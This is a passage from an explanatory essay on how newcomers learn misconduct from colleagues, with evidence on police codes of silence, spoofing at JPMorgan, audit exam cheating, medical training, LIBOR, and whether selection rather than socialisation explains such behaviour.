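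Of the supervisors, 7.6 percent called the code of silence essential, compared with 20.7 percent of other officers. Peacock, Kutnjak Ivkovich and Haberfeld also found that supervisors and line officers had substantially different codes, though the two groups agreed most about the most serious cases. Promotion may change officers' views, or at least their duties, but departments may also promote officers who never strongly supported the code. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

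The prediction about colleagues has strong support. In *Decoding the Code of Silence*, Kutnjak Ivković, Haberfeld and Peacock (2018) surveyed 604 officers from 11 agencies in the Midwest and on the East Coast and found that the main factor in officers' reluctance to report was the belief that others would not report either. In one of their cases, which resembles the example above, an officer punches a handcuffed man in the kidneys for giving the officer's partner a black eye. In a later presentation of these data, *A Comparative Perspective on the Code of Silence and the Related Factors*, they calculated that officers who expected colleagues to report this had about 96 times the odds of saying they would report it themselves, after allowing for rank, seriousness and expected discipline. Kutnjak Ivković, Haberfeld and colleagues (2020) compared five countries in *A comparative study of the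 police code of silence* and again identified expectations about peers as the key variable.

An odds ratio of 96 is large enough to warrant some suspicion. Each officer answered both questions within a minute or so, and one who plans to keep quiet has a good reason to say that everybody else would too. The association may therefore arise partly because officers' own intentions influence their view of their colleagues.

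Officers may also underestimate one another's willingness to report misconduct. In 10 of the 11 cases that Klockars and colleagues used, respondents rated themselves as more willing to report than most officers in their agency. For the beaten car thief, the average ratings were 3.39 for themselves and 3.07 for the others. They can't all be more honest than their colleagues, and some were probably flattering themselves. But if others were sincere, there is more silence in these departments than officers privately favor, and a department might reduce it just by telling officers what their colleagues think.

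### Recruits become more tolerant before they reach the street

In Trautman's survey, 79 percent of recruits agreed that a code of silence exists and is fairly common across the country. Recruits who believe this have a low estimate of *q* before they see any misconduct.

Police academies seem to draw recruits further into the code of silence. *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Academy Socialization on Police Integrity* (Schuck and Rabe-Hemp, 2021) followed 655 recruits at several American academies and found that they rated misconduct and silence about it as less serious at the end of training than at the beginning. Ethics training appeared to soften the change. A companion study of 654 recruits, *Breaking the Code of Silence* (Schuck and Rabe-Hemp, 2022), found that the academy strengthened their adherence to the code. The recruits whose adherence changed most had also changed their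 views of the community, the seriousness of misconduct and the discipline they expected. *Adherence to the police code of silence* (Donner and Maskály, 2023) likewise found recruits less willing to report a fellow officer by the end of the academy.

These studies follow the same people over time, which Van Maanen's monthly questionnaires only partly did. They make it harder to blame field training officers for everything, since the recruits had hardly met one. But in their first week recruits may give the answers they think a police department wants, then answer more candidly six months later. In that case the academy would have changed their honesty with researchers more than their views.

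Among British officers in the Police Federation survey who had been directly involved in a case of misconduct by a colleague, 47 percent said they had reported it and 45 percent said they had not. The share who said they had reported it was 60 percent among officers with less than five years' service and 45 percent among those with more. One might expect the opposite if officers learned silence mainly as beginners. Officers may take longer to learn silence, a younger generation may be more willing to speak, or older officers may have been remembering cases from years when reporting was riskier.

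### New York and the Mollen Commission

New York's mayor, David Dinkins, set up the Mollen Commission in 1992 after police in nearby Suffolk County arrested Michael Dowd, a New York officer, for dealing drugs. New York's own investigators had received allegations against Dowd for years. The commission's *Commission Report* (1994), based on a 22-month investigation, concluded that most officers were honest but afraid to inform on colleagues, in a police culture that rewarded loyalty over integrity.

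Bernard Cawley, a former officer, told the commission, "Cops don't tell on cops." According to the Los Angeles Times' *Investigation of N.Y. Police Hits 'Blue Wall of Reluctance'*, officers of all ranks told the commission that officers generally felt it was better not to know about corruption, much less report it, and the commission saw the same attitude in supervisors and even corruption investigators. A recruit who took a complaint to such a supervisor would have put him in a difficult position.

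Some corrupt officers also told the commission that they first crossed a line by beating people. They said that when they faced no consequences, it became easier to abuse their authority in other ways, including for money. This fits the idea of early complicity and suggests that a beating in front of colleagues can work as an initiation, because everyone present then has something to hide.

This testimony came from officers who had been caught and had strong reason to present themselves as people the job had gradually corrupted. The commission did not follow the recruits who saw the same beatings and went no further. It also found evidence for selection. The department had admitted 88 percent of the officers in the commission's sample to the academy before finishing their background checks. Many of those it later dismissed or suspended for corruption or serious misconduct had warning signs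 in their pasts, so some of them may have needed little teaching from colleagues.

### Charing Cross police station

In February 2022 the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the watchdog for England and Wales, published a report on officers based mainly at Charing Cross police station in central London. Its investigators found messages in which officers joked about rape and domestic violence and used racist and homophobic language. Officers had passed off bullying as "banter". Colleagues told the watchdog that they had been afraid to object in case the others ostracized them, humiliated them or told them to find another job. Nine of the 14 officers the watchdog investigated were still serving when the report came out.

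The advice to find another job is especially threatening to a probationer, whose job is not yet secure. The watchdog's account therefore suggests that the newest officers risked the most by speaking up, although it cannot show how many stayed silent for that reason.

In October 2025 the BBC broadcast a film by a reporter who had worked undercover for seven months as a civilian detention officer in the station's custody suite. He recorded officers making racist remarks, boasting about using force and dismissing a rape allegation. One officer told him that people wore a mask around anyone new until they had worked the newcomer out. Reuss-Ianni had recorded much the same rule in New York four decades earlier. The Metropolitan Police disbanded the custody team, and misconduct panels dismissed several officers that autumn.

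If veterans test newcomers before speaking freely, a probationer who objects early may see little misconduct afterwards, while one who laughs along will see more of it and become more involved. This would help explain why some officers can honestly say they never saw anything wrong at a station where others saw a great deal.

The film does not prove that one team at Charing Cross passed its culture to the next. The force had broken up the earlier team, the custody officers were doing a different job, and similar attitudes may have been common across the force. The BBC also chose the station partly because of its history and broadcast a small selection of what the reporter recorded, so the film can't be used to judge whether Charing Cross was worse than anywhere else. The reporter was not a probationary constable, and no trainer was grading him for a police career. The dismissals followed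 hidden-camera filming, so they don't show whether a new officer at the station could now report a colleague safely.

### The killing of George Floyd

On 25 May 2020, Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin knelt on George Floyd's neck for about nine minutes while Floyd lay handcuffed on the street, and Floyd died. Two officers helping to hold Floyd down, Thomas Lane and J. Alexander Kueng, had finished field training only days before. Chauvin had 19 years' experience and had been one of Kueng's trainers. Lane asked twice whether they should roll Floyd onto his side. Chauvin refused, and Lane did not insist. Kueng checked for a pulse, said he couldn't find one, and did not move Chauvin away.

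Since 2016, Minneapolis had required officers to intervene when a colleague used excessive force. In 2022, a federal jury convicted Kueng and another officer, Tou Thao, of failing to do so, and convicted them and Lane of failing to give Floyd medical help. The rule was evidently not enough to make Kueng and Thao step in. Lane and Kueng seem to have deferred to a senior officer who they assumed knew better, as recruits learn to do during months of field training. Fear of ostracism may not be the main explanation, since Lane did speak up.

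At Derek Chauvin's 2021 trial for the murder of George Floyd, the police chief and other Minneapolis officers testified against him. Kutnjak Ivković and colleagues contrast this with the beating of Rodney King in 1991, when 23 officers were at the scene and none reported it. *The Pressing Need to Study the Code of Silence* more cautiously calls the testimony a small crack in the wall. The department's first public statement about Floyd's death had described a medical incident and did not mention that Chauvin knelt on him. By the time of the trial, people around the world had seen a bystander's video, so testifying carried little of the risk that a recruit takes by being the first to report.

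### Training officers to stop one another

In 2016, well before Floyd's death, the New Orleans Police Department introduced Ethical Policing Is Courageous (EPIC), a program that trains officers to intervene when a colleague is about to make a mistake. Ervin Staub, a psychologist who studied why bystanders fail to act, helped introduce it. Officers practise both intervening and accepting it when a colleague intervenes with them. Trainers present intervening as a way to save a colleague's career, so the program draws on the loyalty that usually keeps officers quiet.

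In the payoff example, a recruit who stops the punch has nothing to report. But suppose that she loses 20 points in embarrassment by trying to stop her partner, and that trying works half the time. When it fails, she stays silent and loses another 24 points, the loss from silence when *q* is 10 percent. Her expected loss is 20 plus half of 24, or 32, so she is still better off doing nothing and losing 24. If her partner has agreed in advance to take such interventions well and the embarrassment falls to 10, her expected loss is 22, and she steps in. Training only the recruits would therefore miss much of the benefit. Lane had already managed to ask the question, and the person who refused was the one who most needed the training.

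Floyd's death created a large demand for such courses. In 2020, Georgetown University's law school and the law firm Sheppard Mullin launched a national successor to EPIC called Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement (ABLE), and several hundred agencies have since joined. To join, an agency must commit to training all its officers and provide letters of support from community groups. These conditions may keep out departments that only want a certificate, but they also mean that the agencies that join are probably more committed to reform than those that don't. A simple comparison between the two groups would therefore overstate the program's effect, and the number of members measures only its popularity.

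The evidence that peer-intervention training changes conduct is much thinner. The case for EPIC rests largely on the experience of New Orleans, where the police department was under a federal court agreement from 2013 that also changed its supervision, rules on force and investigations. If force or complaints fell in those years, the training could have contributed, but nobody can tell from the totals how much. Officers' opinions of a course cannot replace evidence about their conduct. In the survey by Weisburd and colleagues, 82.2 percent of those who had received ethics training thought such training effective at preventing abuse of authority, but the researchers cautioned that this did not establish that it worked.

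Rules may help where training alone doesn't. Rothwell and Baldwin (2007), in *Whistle-Blowing and the Code of Silence in Police Agencies*, tested nine features of agencies' policies and structure, and a policy requiring officers to report misconduct was one of only two that predicted whistle-blowing. Such a policy lets a recruit tell colleagues she had no choice, an excuse they might accept. But agencies where officers already report one another may be the ones that adopt the policy, and a written duty can fail, as it did in Minneapolis.

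A department could get better evidence on intervention training by staggering it across precincts in random order and having outsiders review a sample of body-camera footage from each. The reviewers could record how often an officer steps in and whether the colleague stops, without relying on anyone to report it.

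## How rule-breaking is taught in factories, banks, audit firms and hospitals

Police recruits learn how to do forbidden things and why their colleagues think these things are all right. The American sociologist Edwin Sutherland thought that people learn all crime this way. He argued in his theory of *differential association*, which reached its final form in a 1947 textbook, that people learn the techniques, motives and rationalizations for crime from others, mostly in close groups.

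Sutherland argued that a person turns to crime after encountering more "definitions" that favour breaking the law than oppose it. A definition is a way of describing an act, so "everybody pads their expenses" and "that's theft" are competing definitions of the same inflated expense claim. Sutherland gave more weight to definitions encountered often, over a long period, early on, or from people who matter to the person. Colleagues should have more influence than a compliance department on all these counts. A trainee auditor, for example, may take an ethics course once a year but sit beside the same colleagues all week.

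Sutherland was concerned with crime in business as much as street crime. He introduced the term "white-collar crime" in 1939, partly to attack the idea that poverty causes crime, since executives who break the law are not poor. His 1949 book on the subject includes accounts from young men who took sales jobs and learned from employers and fellow salesmen how to cheat customers.

Sutherland's theory is hard to test, because nobody can count the arguments for and against breaking the law that a person has heard. If an apparently honest clerk steals, a supporter of the theory can always assume that the clerk had heard enough excuses. Some offenders also seem to need no teacher. Sutherland's student Donald Cressey interviewed imprisoned embezzlers and found that they had typically acted alone, telling themselves they were only borrowing the money. They had learned the technique through ordinary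 bookkeeping, and anybody in business might have picked up the excuse.

### How a practice outlasts the people who started it

Sutherland explained how an individual learns to break rules. In *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations*, Ashforth and Anand (2003) asked how corruption becomes so embedded in an organization that its members more or less take it for granted. They described three processes that reinforce one another.

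*Institutionalization* turns an initial corrupt act into a routine. The first act often comes from the leadership, according to Aizawa's summary of the model in *Why Corruptions Become Normalized?*. If it works, people repeat it until nobody remembers deciding to do it. *Rationalization* gives people reasons to see the routine as acceptable or even admirable. *Socialization* leads newcomers, who might otherwise object, to accept it.

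Ashforth and Anand described three routes by which newcomers come to take part in misconduct. A hypothetical trainee at an audit firm where colleagues share answers to internal exams could follow any of them. In *cooptation*, rewards change her attitude. Using the answers frees her evenings, and she soon finds it easy to believe that the exams are pointless. In *incrementalism*, each step is only slightly worse than the one before. She asks a colleague which topics came up on one exam, looks at the questions before the next, and has the answers by the third. In *compromise*, she starts cheating while trying to solve a different problem. A client's deadline and an exam fall on the same night, and using a colleague's answers lets her meet both obligations.

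Anand said in the University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual* that in most cases "the behavior creeps up on people". That describes incrementalism and compromise better than it describes a recruit whose trainer orders him to lie on his first shift.

The model organizes earlier research and known scandals without testing them against a comparison group. It is meant to explain corruption that had persisted, so it is little help in estimating how often newcomers refuse, leave or stop a practice. It also applies only where someone, at least at the beginning, does something that outsiders would recognize as corrupt.

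What the sociologist Diane Vaughan called *normalization of deviance* can happen without anyone knowingly doing wrong. Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, killing all seven people on board. Engineers first saw damage to the rubber seals in these joints after a flight in 1981. The design did not allow for such damage, but that flight had returned safely, so they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flights continued. Over the following years they accepted worse damage in the same way.

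Vaughan expected to find that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule, but in her 1996 book she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules and had formally recorded the decisions that later looked reckless. Some readers think she was too lenient on the managers, because the night before the accident, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching. Her account still describes a different kind of learning, in which a new engineer would have learned from official documents that some seal damage was normal, and nobody would have told him to keep it quiet.

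### The tap

Bensman and Gerver (1963), in *Crime and Punishment in the Factory*, used participant observation to study how workers at an American aircraft factory knowingly broke a rule.

Workers on the wing assembly line had to push bolts through a plate and into nuts that other workers had fixed inside the wing earlier. The holes and nuts often did not line up. A worker could have the section taken apart and redone, or wait one to three days while engineers approved a special repair. He could also use a tap, a very hard steel screw with slots to carry away waste metal. Forcing the tap into the nut cut new threads over the old ones, and the bolt then went in at whatever angle the hole allowed.

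The nuts gripped their bolts tightly so that vibration in flight would not loosen them. A tapped nut lost much of this grip, and the bolt might eventually fall out. Tapping also hid the misalignment from the mechanics who later maintained the aircraft. The factory treated tapping as the most serious offence against good workmanship and could dismiss a worker just for possessing a tap. Yet at least half of the workers in a position to use a tap owned one, and senior mechanics had several sizes.

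Experienced mechanics taught newcomers in stages. At first, a mechanic would come over, try the legitimate methods, and then tap the nut himself while warning the newcomer about getting caught. Later the newcomer could borrow a tap, and eventually he got his own. He also learned that a good worker tried everything else first and never tapped in front of an inspector. Colleagues thought less of a man who used the tap too readily. This is close to what Sutherland described, except that the mechanics taught limits along with the technique and the excuse.

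Foremen allowed tapping because they were responsible for output, and a wing that waited three days for paperwork held up the line. The factory's own inspectors worked among the mechanics every day and depended on their cooperation, so they usually avoided situations where they would have to notice. Air Force inspectors were outsiders, and mechanics hid their taps when they came near. If one of these inspectors caught a mechanic, the foreman lectured him sternly, but both the foreman and the mechanic knew that the job would soon require a tap again.

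Bensman and Gerver used the case to question the view that people who deviate are rejecting the norms of their social system. The mechanics broke the rule to meet the factory's production targets. Keeping the rule was also useful because it limited tapping and gave managers something to point to if the Air Force complained. The study covers one factory and doesn't trace what happened to the aircraft, so it can't show how many tapped nuts failed.

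### Spoofing at JPMorgan

Traders on JPMorgan's precious-metals desk practised *spoofing*, which means trying to move the price by placing orders one intends to cancel. How they learned it is unusually well documented, because several of them testified about it under oath.

A spoofer who wants to buy gold below the market price places a small, genuine order at the lower price, then places large orders to sell. Other traders see what looks like extra supply and lower their prices. This fills his small order, and he cancels the large ones. In one 2010 episode the jury heard about, the trader Gregg Smith ordered five gold contracts, placed orders to sell 170, bought his five as the price fell and cancelled the sell orders, all within about three seconds.

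John Edmonds joined the desk in 2009. He admitted in his 2018 plea that he had learned to spoof from more senior traders and had done it hundreds of times with his supervisors' knowledge and consent, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Precious Metals Trader Pleads Guilty to Commodities Fraud and Spoofing Conspiracy*. He told the jury he had never reported anybody because he would have been fired from his dream job.

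Christian Trunz joined Bear Stearns straight from college, shortly before JPMorgan bought it. He testified that he sat next to Smith for years and often pulled up a chair to watch him trade (Spence, 2022, *Former JPMorgan trader reveals how his mentor taught him*). Smith clicked so fast when he spoofed that colleagues could hear it and joked that he should put ice on his fingers. "This was an open strategy on the desk," Trunz said. He said the traders saw it as a battle between the bank and the computer algorithms that were taking over the market, a view that cast the victim as a machine that had started the fight.

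Corey Flaum, who had worked beside Smith at Bear Stearns, testified that nobody ever called spoofing legal or illegal, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ex Bear Stearns trader who aided spoofing probes avoids prison*. If so, a newcomer might have learned to spoof much as a new engineer learned to accept damaged seals. But the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Gregg Smith* (2025), which upheld three traders' convictions, recounts evidence that at least some of them knew spoofing was wrong. Michael Nowak, who ran the desk, coached Trunz before a compliance review, saying, "Remember, every order we placed, we intended to trade." Edmonds heard Smith say "There goes the business" after compliance officials told traders to stop spoofing.

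Christopher Jordan, a trader tried separately, told the FBI in 2018 that he hadn't thought he was doing anything wrong. But in a 2010 deposition, he had sworn that he never placed an order he didn't mean to execute. He may have thought spoofing was harmless but known that a regulator would disagree. The exchange's rule and the banks' policies at the time prohibited manipulation but didn't use the word "spoofing".

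The three witnesses had reasons to blame their teachers. All had pleaded guilty and were cooperating with prosecutors, and all avoided prison. Edmonds also admitted during cross-examination that he had earlier lied, as BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported. The trading records support their testimony that spoofing took place, but can't show who taught whom. In a sample of 100 episodes, 79.11 percent of the contracts in Smith's genuine orders were filled, compared with 0.18 percent in his suspected spoof orders. The jury convicted Smith and Nowak of fraud, spoofing and attempted price manipulation, but acquitted them of conspiracy. The acquittal is compatible with teaching, because a junior trader can copy a colleague without the two of them agreeing to anything.

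It is less clear whether Edmonds and Trunz would have traded honestly at another bank. Flaum said that manipulation was widespread in precious metals trading, and traders elsewhere faced the same algorithms. Studies of how financial advisers' conduct changes when they get new coworkers can better isolate colleagues' influence than testimony from one desk.

### Shared answers at audit firms

Auditors check whether companies' accounts are honest, and their firms make them take exams on the rules, including those on integrity. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has found that people at several firms shared answers.

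In June 2025 the PCAOB (2025) fined the Dutch firms of Deloitte and PwC $3 million each and EY's Dutch firm $2.5 million. It found that hundreds of professionals at each firm, including partners, had shared or received exam answers between 2018 and 2022. Some of the exams covered professional independence and integrity. At Deloitte and PwC the practice extended to senior leaders. The firms neither admitted nor denied the findings.

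A year earlier, the PCAOB (2024) had fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, a record for the regulator, for five years of sharing exam answers and for misinforming investigators about what it knew. It also barred the firm's former head of assurance. According to WTTL's *PCAOB auditor cheating reflects inappropriate tone at the top*, KPMG's chief executive learned that the firm's statements to investigators were inaccurate and told nobody for months, until a second whistleblower came forward. By the time of the fine, the PCAOB had sanctioned nine firms for exam cheating since 2021.

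Unlike spoofing, which a trader can do alone, sharing exam answers requires a colleague who either offers them or agrees to a request. A new auditor who receives the answers from a manager also learns that the manager does not take the exam seriously. However, the PCAOB did not say in its announcements who usually made the first approach. The Dutch regulator blamed poor examples from senior staff, time pressure, commercial interests and a lack of leadership (DutchNews.nl, 2025). Most of these would push an auditor towards cheating even if no senior colleague had ever cheated.

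The direct harm is hard to measure because nobody knows how many audits were worse because an auditor had not learned the material. But the exams were one way the firms checked that their staff were competent, and for about five years the firms could not rely on the results.

### Ethical erosion in medical training

Medical students attend ethics lectures, then spend long periods on hospital wards, where senior doctors teach and grade them. In 1994 Frederic Hafferty and Ronald Franks argued that, whatever the lectures say, students learn much of their ethics from a *hidden curriculum*, meaning what they pick up from how doctors behave and how the hospital runs.

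The same year, Chris Feudtner, Dimitri Christakis and Nicholas Christakis published a survey of third- and fourth-year students at six Pennsylvania medical schools. Of the 665 who replied, 58 percent said they had done something they believed was unethical, and 52 percent said they had misled a patient. Sixty-one percent had seen another member of the medical team do something they thought was unethical, and 62 percent believed that at least some of their ethical principles had eroded or disappeared.

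Students who had witnessed unethical behaviour had about 1.45 times the odds of having acted improperly to fit in with the team. They were also more likely to have done so for fear of a poor evaluation. Police recruits who depend on a trainer's grades face the same problem. The association among students could also arise because those who are quick to notice ethical problems notice them in themselves as well as in others. Only 36 percent of the students replied, and those who felt guilty about their own behaviour may have been more or less willing to answer than the rest.

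Hospitals often let students practise pelvic examinations on women under anaesthetic, sometimes without asking the women first. Peter Ubel and colleagues surveyed students at five medical schools in the Philadelphia area and reported in 2003 that those who had finished their placement in obstetrics and gynaecology thought it less important to ask for consent than those who had not yet done it. Something about the placement probably changed their views, because students usually take placements in different orders for scheduling reasons, and the ones who cared least about consent are unlikely to have simply gone first.

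The cause might have been the example of senior doctors, the awkwardness of asking, or a need to believe afterwards that what they had done was fine. The practice was legal in most of the country, and the doctors who taught it may have regarded it as ordinary training. The US health department told hospitals in 2024 that they must get written consent.

### A defect or a condition of the work?

People who defend these practices often argue that the work couldn't go on without them. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann gave this argument a theoretical basis in 1964 with his idea of *useful illegality*. By "illegality" he meant any breach of an organization's formal rules, whether or not it was also against the law. An organization faces conflicting demands, such as speed and safety, but its official rules have to be consistent with one another, so it can't write down everything it needs people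 to do. Members meet the remaining needs by breaking rules, and managers who understand this don't stop them.

Trade unions have shown many times that he had a point. In a work-to-rule, employees follow every regulation exactly, which slows work so much that unions can use the tactic instead of a strike.

Many hospitals require nurses to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine before giving a dose. Ross Koppel and colleagues reported in 2008 that nurses at five American hospitals had developed 15 kinds of workaround, and they identified 31 causes, such as unreadable barcodes, flat batteries and poor wireless coverage. If the scanner is broken and the patient is in pain, a nurse who follows the rule has to withhold medicine. But some nurses also kept spare copies of patients' barcodes and scanned those, which saves time but removes the protection against giving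 a drug to the wrong person. A new nurse could easily learn from the same colleague that it is normal both to skip the scan when the scanner is broken and to scan a spare copy to save time.

Carl Klockars, who later developed the invented cases for measuring police integrity, considered a harder choice in his 1980 essay "The Dirty Harry Problem". In the 1971 film, Inspector Harry Callahan tortures a kidnapper to find out where he has buried a girl alive, but she is already dead. Klockars asked what an officer should do when only a "dirty" method seems likely to achieve an urgent and unquestionably good end. He concluded that the officer can't remain innocent, because he must either do something wrong or let the victim die. Klockars thought that the police should punish officers who use dirty methods even for good ends, partly because officers are too ready to assume that a suspect is guilty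 and that nothing else will work.

Luhmann, unlike Klockars, was describing what organizations need, and a practice can be useful to an organization while harming everyone else. At the company that Jenkins and Delbridge studied, employees accepted lying as part of the job, and it had been central to the firm's commercial success from the start. Spoofing was useful to JPMorgan in the same sense. Over eight years, 15 traders in precious metals and Treasury markets cost other market participants more than $300 million, and the bank paid more than $920 million to settle the case (Fortune, 2020).

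Breaking a rule can help with the immediate work but cause problems later. When a mechanic tapped a nut, the people who had drilled the hole in the wrong place didn't find out, so they kept making the same mistake. Refusing to fit the bolt would have delayed one wing, but it might eventually have led to the fault on the line being fixed. An organization that relies on useful illegality also loses control over how far workers take it, because it can't openly teach newcomers where to stop. The mechanics had a rule of thumb about using the tap last, but they could enforce it only through their opinion of one another.

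### Telling the cases apart

To separate a workable breach from a harmful one, it helps to ask whether the work would really stop if everybody followed the rule, and whether the workers could tell the people protected by the rule what they were doing and still carry on.

| Practice | Would the work stop without it? | Could workers disclose it and carry on? |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a broken scanner and checking the wristband by eye | Yes, for that dose | Probably, if the nurse records it |
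| Scanning a spare copy of the barcode | No, if the scanner works | No |
| Tapping a nut without approval | It would slow down badly | Not to the Air Force |
| Sharing exam answers | No, though staff would need study time | No |
| Spoofing | No, traders could place genuine orders | No, it works only if others are deceived |

A practice that passes both should usually become an official exception, with each use recorded, while one that fails both is misconduct, even if it feels normal to the people doing it. Tapping is harder to classify because the factory needed some way to deal with crooked holes, but its engineers already had an approval process. The sensible remedy was to shorten approval from three days to an hour. If managers refuse, they are choosing to have the rule broken, and it seems unfair for the newest mechanic to lose his job over it.

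The most useful question is whether the group hides the practice from outsiders, and newcomers can often answer it themselves. A trainee may not know the law on cancelled orders, but he can tell that his boss is rehearsing a story for compliance. The spoofers hid nothing from one another, so openness within the group is not evidence of innocence.

Both questions have limits. Challenger's engineers told their managers about the seal damage and could have passed the test, although the astronauts were the ones at risk and might have answered differently. Dirty Harry always fails, because no suspect agrees to be tortured, even to save a life. People who think torture is sometimes right will see this as a fault in the test. One reply, based on Klockars's view, is that an officer who is sure enough to torture someone should also be prepared to admit it and accept the punishment.

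### LIBOR and the question of what the rule was

People sometimes disagree about whether there was a violation. LIBOR, the London Inter-bank Offered Rate, was a benchmark that set the interest on loans and contracts around the world. Each day, each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it could borrow, and the published figure was the average after the highest and lowest submissions were removed. Traders whose profits depended on the figure asked the colleagues who made the submissions to raise or lower them. EURIBOR, the euro counterpart, worked in a similar way.

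An invented example shows why the requests were worth making. A submitter honestly believes that his bank could borrow at anything from 2.50 to 2.53 percent. At a trader's request, he submits 2.53 instead of 2.50. If his is one of eight submissions that are averaged, the published rate rises by 0.03 ÷ 8, or 0.00375 percentage points. On a three-month contract covering $10 billion, the trader's side gains about $94,000 and the other side loses the same amount.

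Tom Hayes, who traded at UBS and Citigroup, received a 14-year prison sentence in 2015 for conspiracy to defraud, which an appeal court reduced to 11. He admitted asking for submissions that suited his trading, but said he wanted only figures within the range that the submitter could honestly choose. The judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission influenced by trading advantage could not be a genuine answer. Hayes and Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader convicted over EURIBOR, also argued that prosecutors had pursued them for normal commercial practices to appease public anger, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Supreme Court quashes City traders’ fraud convictions* (2025).

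In *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions. It held that a bank's borrowing rate was a matter of opinion, so a submission was false only if it differed from what the submitter really thought. Whether it did was a question of fact for the jury. In one example, a submitter could honestly answer 2.53 despite the motive behind it, but not 2.60. The court did not call the practice acceptable, and it said there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes.

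On 7 October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed five more convictions. The Serious Fraud Office, which had brought the cases, did not oppose the appeals and had already decided not to retry Hayes and Palombo. AP's *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* reports that nine bankers were convicted and 11 acquitted in the whole investigation. The courts have now overturned seven of the nine convictions, and the other two men had pleaded guilty.

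One of the five was Jonathan Mathew, a junior trader and LIBOR submitter at Barclays, who said at his 2016 trial that he had done what his boss taught him. He learned a questionable custom if his boss taught him to choose among honest figures, but fraud if he was taught to submit figures he didn't believe. The two lessons would have sounded similar to a junior trader, and without a retrial no jury will decide which one he learned.

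## Rival explanations in hiring and in the demands of the job

A junior trader who says his boss taught him to break rules may be right. But he might also have chosen the job because he already liked bending rules, or anyone in the same position might have broken them. Psychologists and economists have developed both alternative explanations, and each can account for a lot of behaviour that looks learned.

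### Attraction, selection and attrition

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider set out the best-known version of the selection argument in a 1987 article, "The People Make the Place". In his *attraction-selection-attrition* model, people apply to organizations that seem to suit them, organizations hire applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Each step makes the staff more alike. Schneider traced the process back to the founder, whose goals determine who joins first, and thought an organization's culture was largely a result of the people in it.

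Schneider's model describes organizations in general, but it applies easily to misconduct. A firm known for aggressive selling attracts people who don't mind selling aggressively. Its managers hire applicants who resemble them, and scrupulous recruits soon resign. This process could leave an office full of people who mislead customers, and an observer might assume that they learned it from one another.

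Attrition alone can make it look as if workers learn misconduct from colleagues. Suppose a police department hires 100 recruits, of whom 30 think it is fine to rough up suspects. Over five years, all 30 stay and 40 of the other 70 resign. Surveys would find this attitude in 30 percent of the recruits but 50 percent of the five-year veterans, even though nobody had changed their mind.

### Students who go into finance

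*Trustworthiness in the Financial Industry* (Gill, Heinz and colleagues, 2020) tested whether less trustworthy people go into finance by measuring the trustworthiness of 265 business and economics students at Goethe University Frankfurt before they started their careers.

In 2013 the students said how readily they could imagine working in various industries and then played a trust game. In the game, one player receives 8 euros and can send any whole number of them to a second player. The experimenters triple this amount, and the second player decides how much to give back. If the first player sends all 8 euros, the second receives 24 and could return half, leaving each with 12, or keep everything. Each student stated how much they would return for every amount they might receive, and the average share returned was the measure of trustworthiness.

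In late 2019 and early 2020 the researchers contacted the students again and traced the first permanent jobs of 221 of them.

| Group | Students | Average share returned in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Low interest in finance | 73 | 24.4% |
| Medium interest in finance | 93 | 21.5% |
| High interest in finance | 99 | 16.6% |
| First job outside finance | 146 | 22.7% |
| First job in finance | 75 | 14.8% |

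Students who later worked in finance had returned about a third less than the others, years before they took the job. Some students already had internships in finance by 2013, but the link between interest in finance and returning less was just as strong among those with no experience of the industry.

Employers did not correct the pattern. First jobs were known for 83 of the students with the highest interest in finance. The 46 who went into the industry had returned 11.7 percent, compared with 20.8 percent for the 37 who went elsewhere. Banks may have preferred the less trustworthy candidates, perhaps because they came across as more competitive. But some of the 37 may have changed their minds about finance, so the difference doesn't show what employers were looking for.

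This is good evidence that people who enter finance differ from their classmates before they start work, but weaker evidence that selection causes misconduct in banks, because students could keep all the money without breaking a rule or lying. Whether a student went into finance also accounted for only 5 percent of the variation in the share returned, so the groups overlapped a great deal. All the students came from one university in Germany's financial capital, and less trustworthy students may not favour finance elsewhere.

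### Dishonesty and public service in India and Denmark

Studies of public service suggest that the same career can attract opposite kinds of people in different countries.

For *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2014), Hanna and Wang asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and write down the results. Higher numbers earned more money. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but 34 percent reported totals that an honest person would reach less than 1 percent of the time. Students with high totals were 6.3 percent more likely to want a government job. Students who kept more of a sum they could have given to charity were also more likely to want one.

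Hanna and Wang also checked whether the dice task was related to real misconduct. They gave it to 165 government nurses, with sweets as the reward, and compared the results with records from surprise visits to their health centres. Nurses with above-median totals were 7.1 percent more likely to be fraudulently absent, meaning they collected pay for a day they hadn't worked. This suggests that the task measures something relevant to corruption, but because the nurses were already in their jobs, it can't show whether they were dishonest when they started.

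*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2015) found the reverse in Denmark, which regularly ranks among the least corrupt countries in the world. The researchers gave an online test to 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. In each of 40 rounds, a student silently guessed the result of a die roll, watched the roll on the screen and then reported the guess. A reported guess that matched the roll paid 2 kroner, or about 33 US cents.

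An honest student will guess right about one time in six, so the researchers could estimate how often each student cheated. If *Y* is the number of correct guesses a student reports, the estimate is:

cheat rate = (6/5) × (*Y*/40 − 1/6)

A student who claims 20 correct guesses has an estimated cheat rate of 40 percent. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36 percent of the time on average, compared with 46 percent for the rest. This gap was small compared with the variation between individuals. Around one student in six hardly cheated, and around one in five cheated almost every time.

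Hanna and Wang's model of career choice offers a way to reconcile the two countries. A person prefers the government if

*k* + *g*(*P*, *C*) > *f*(*A*)

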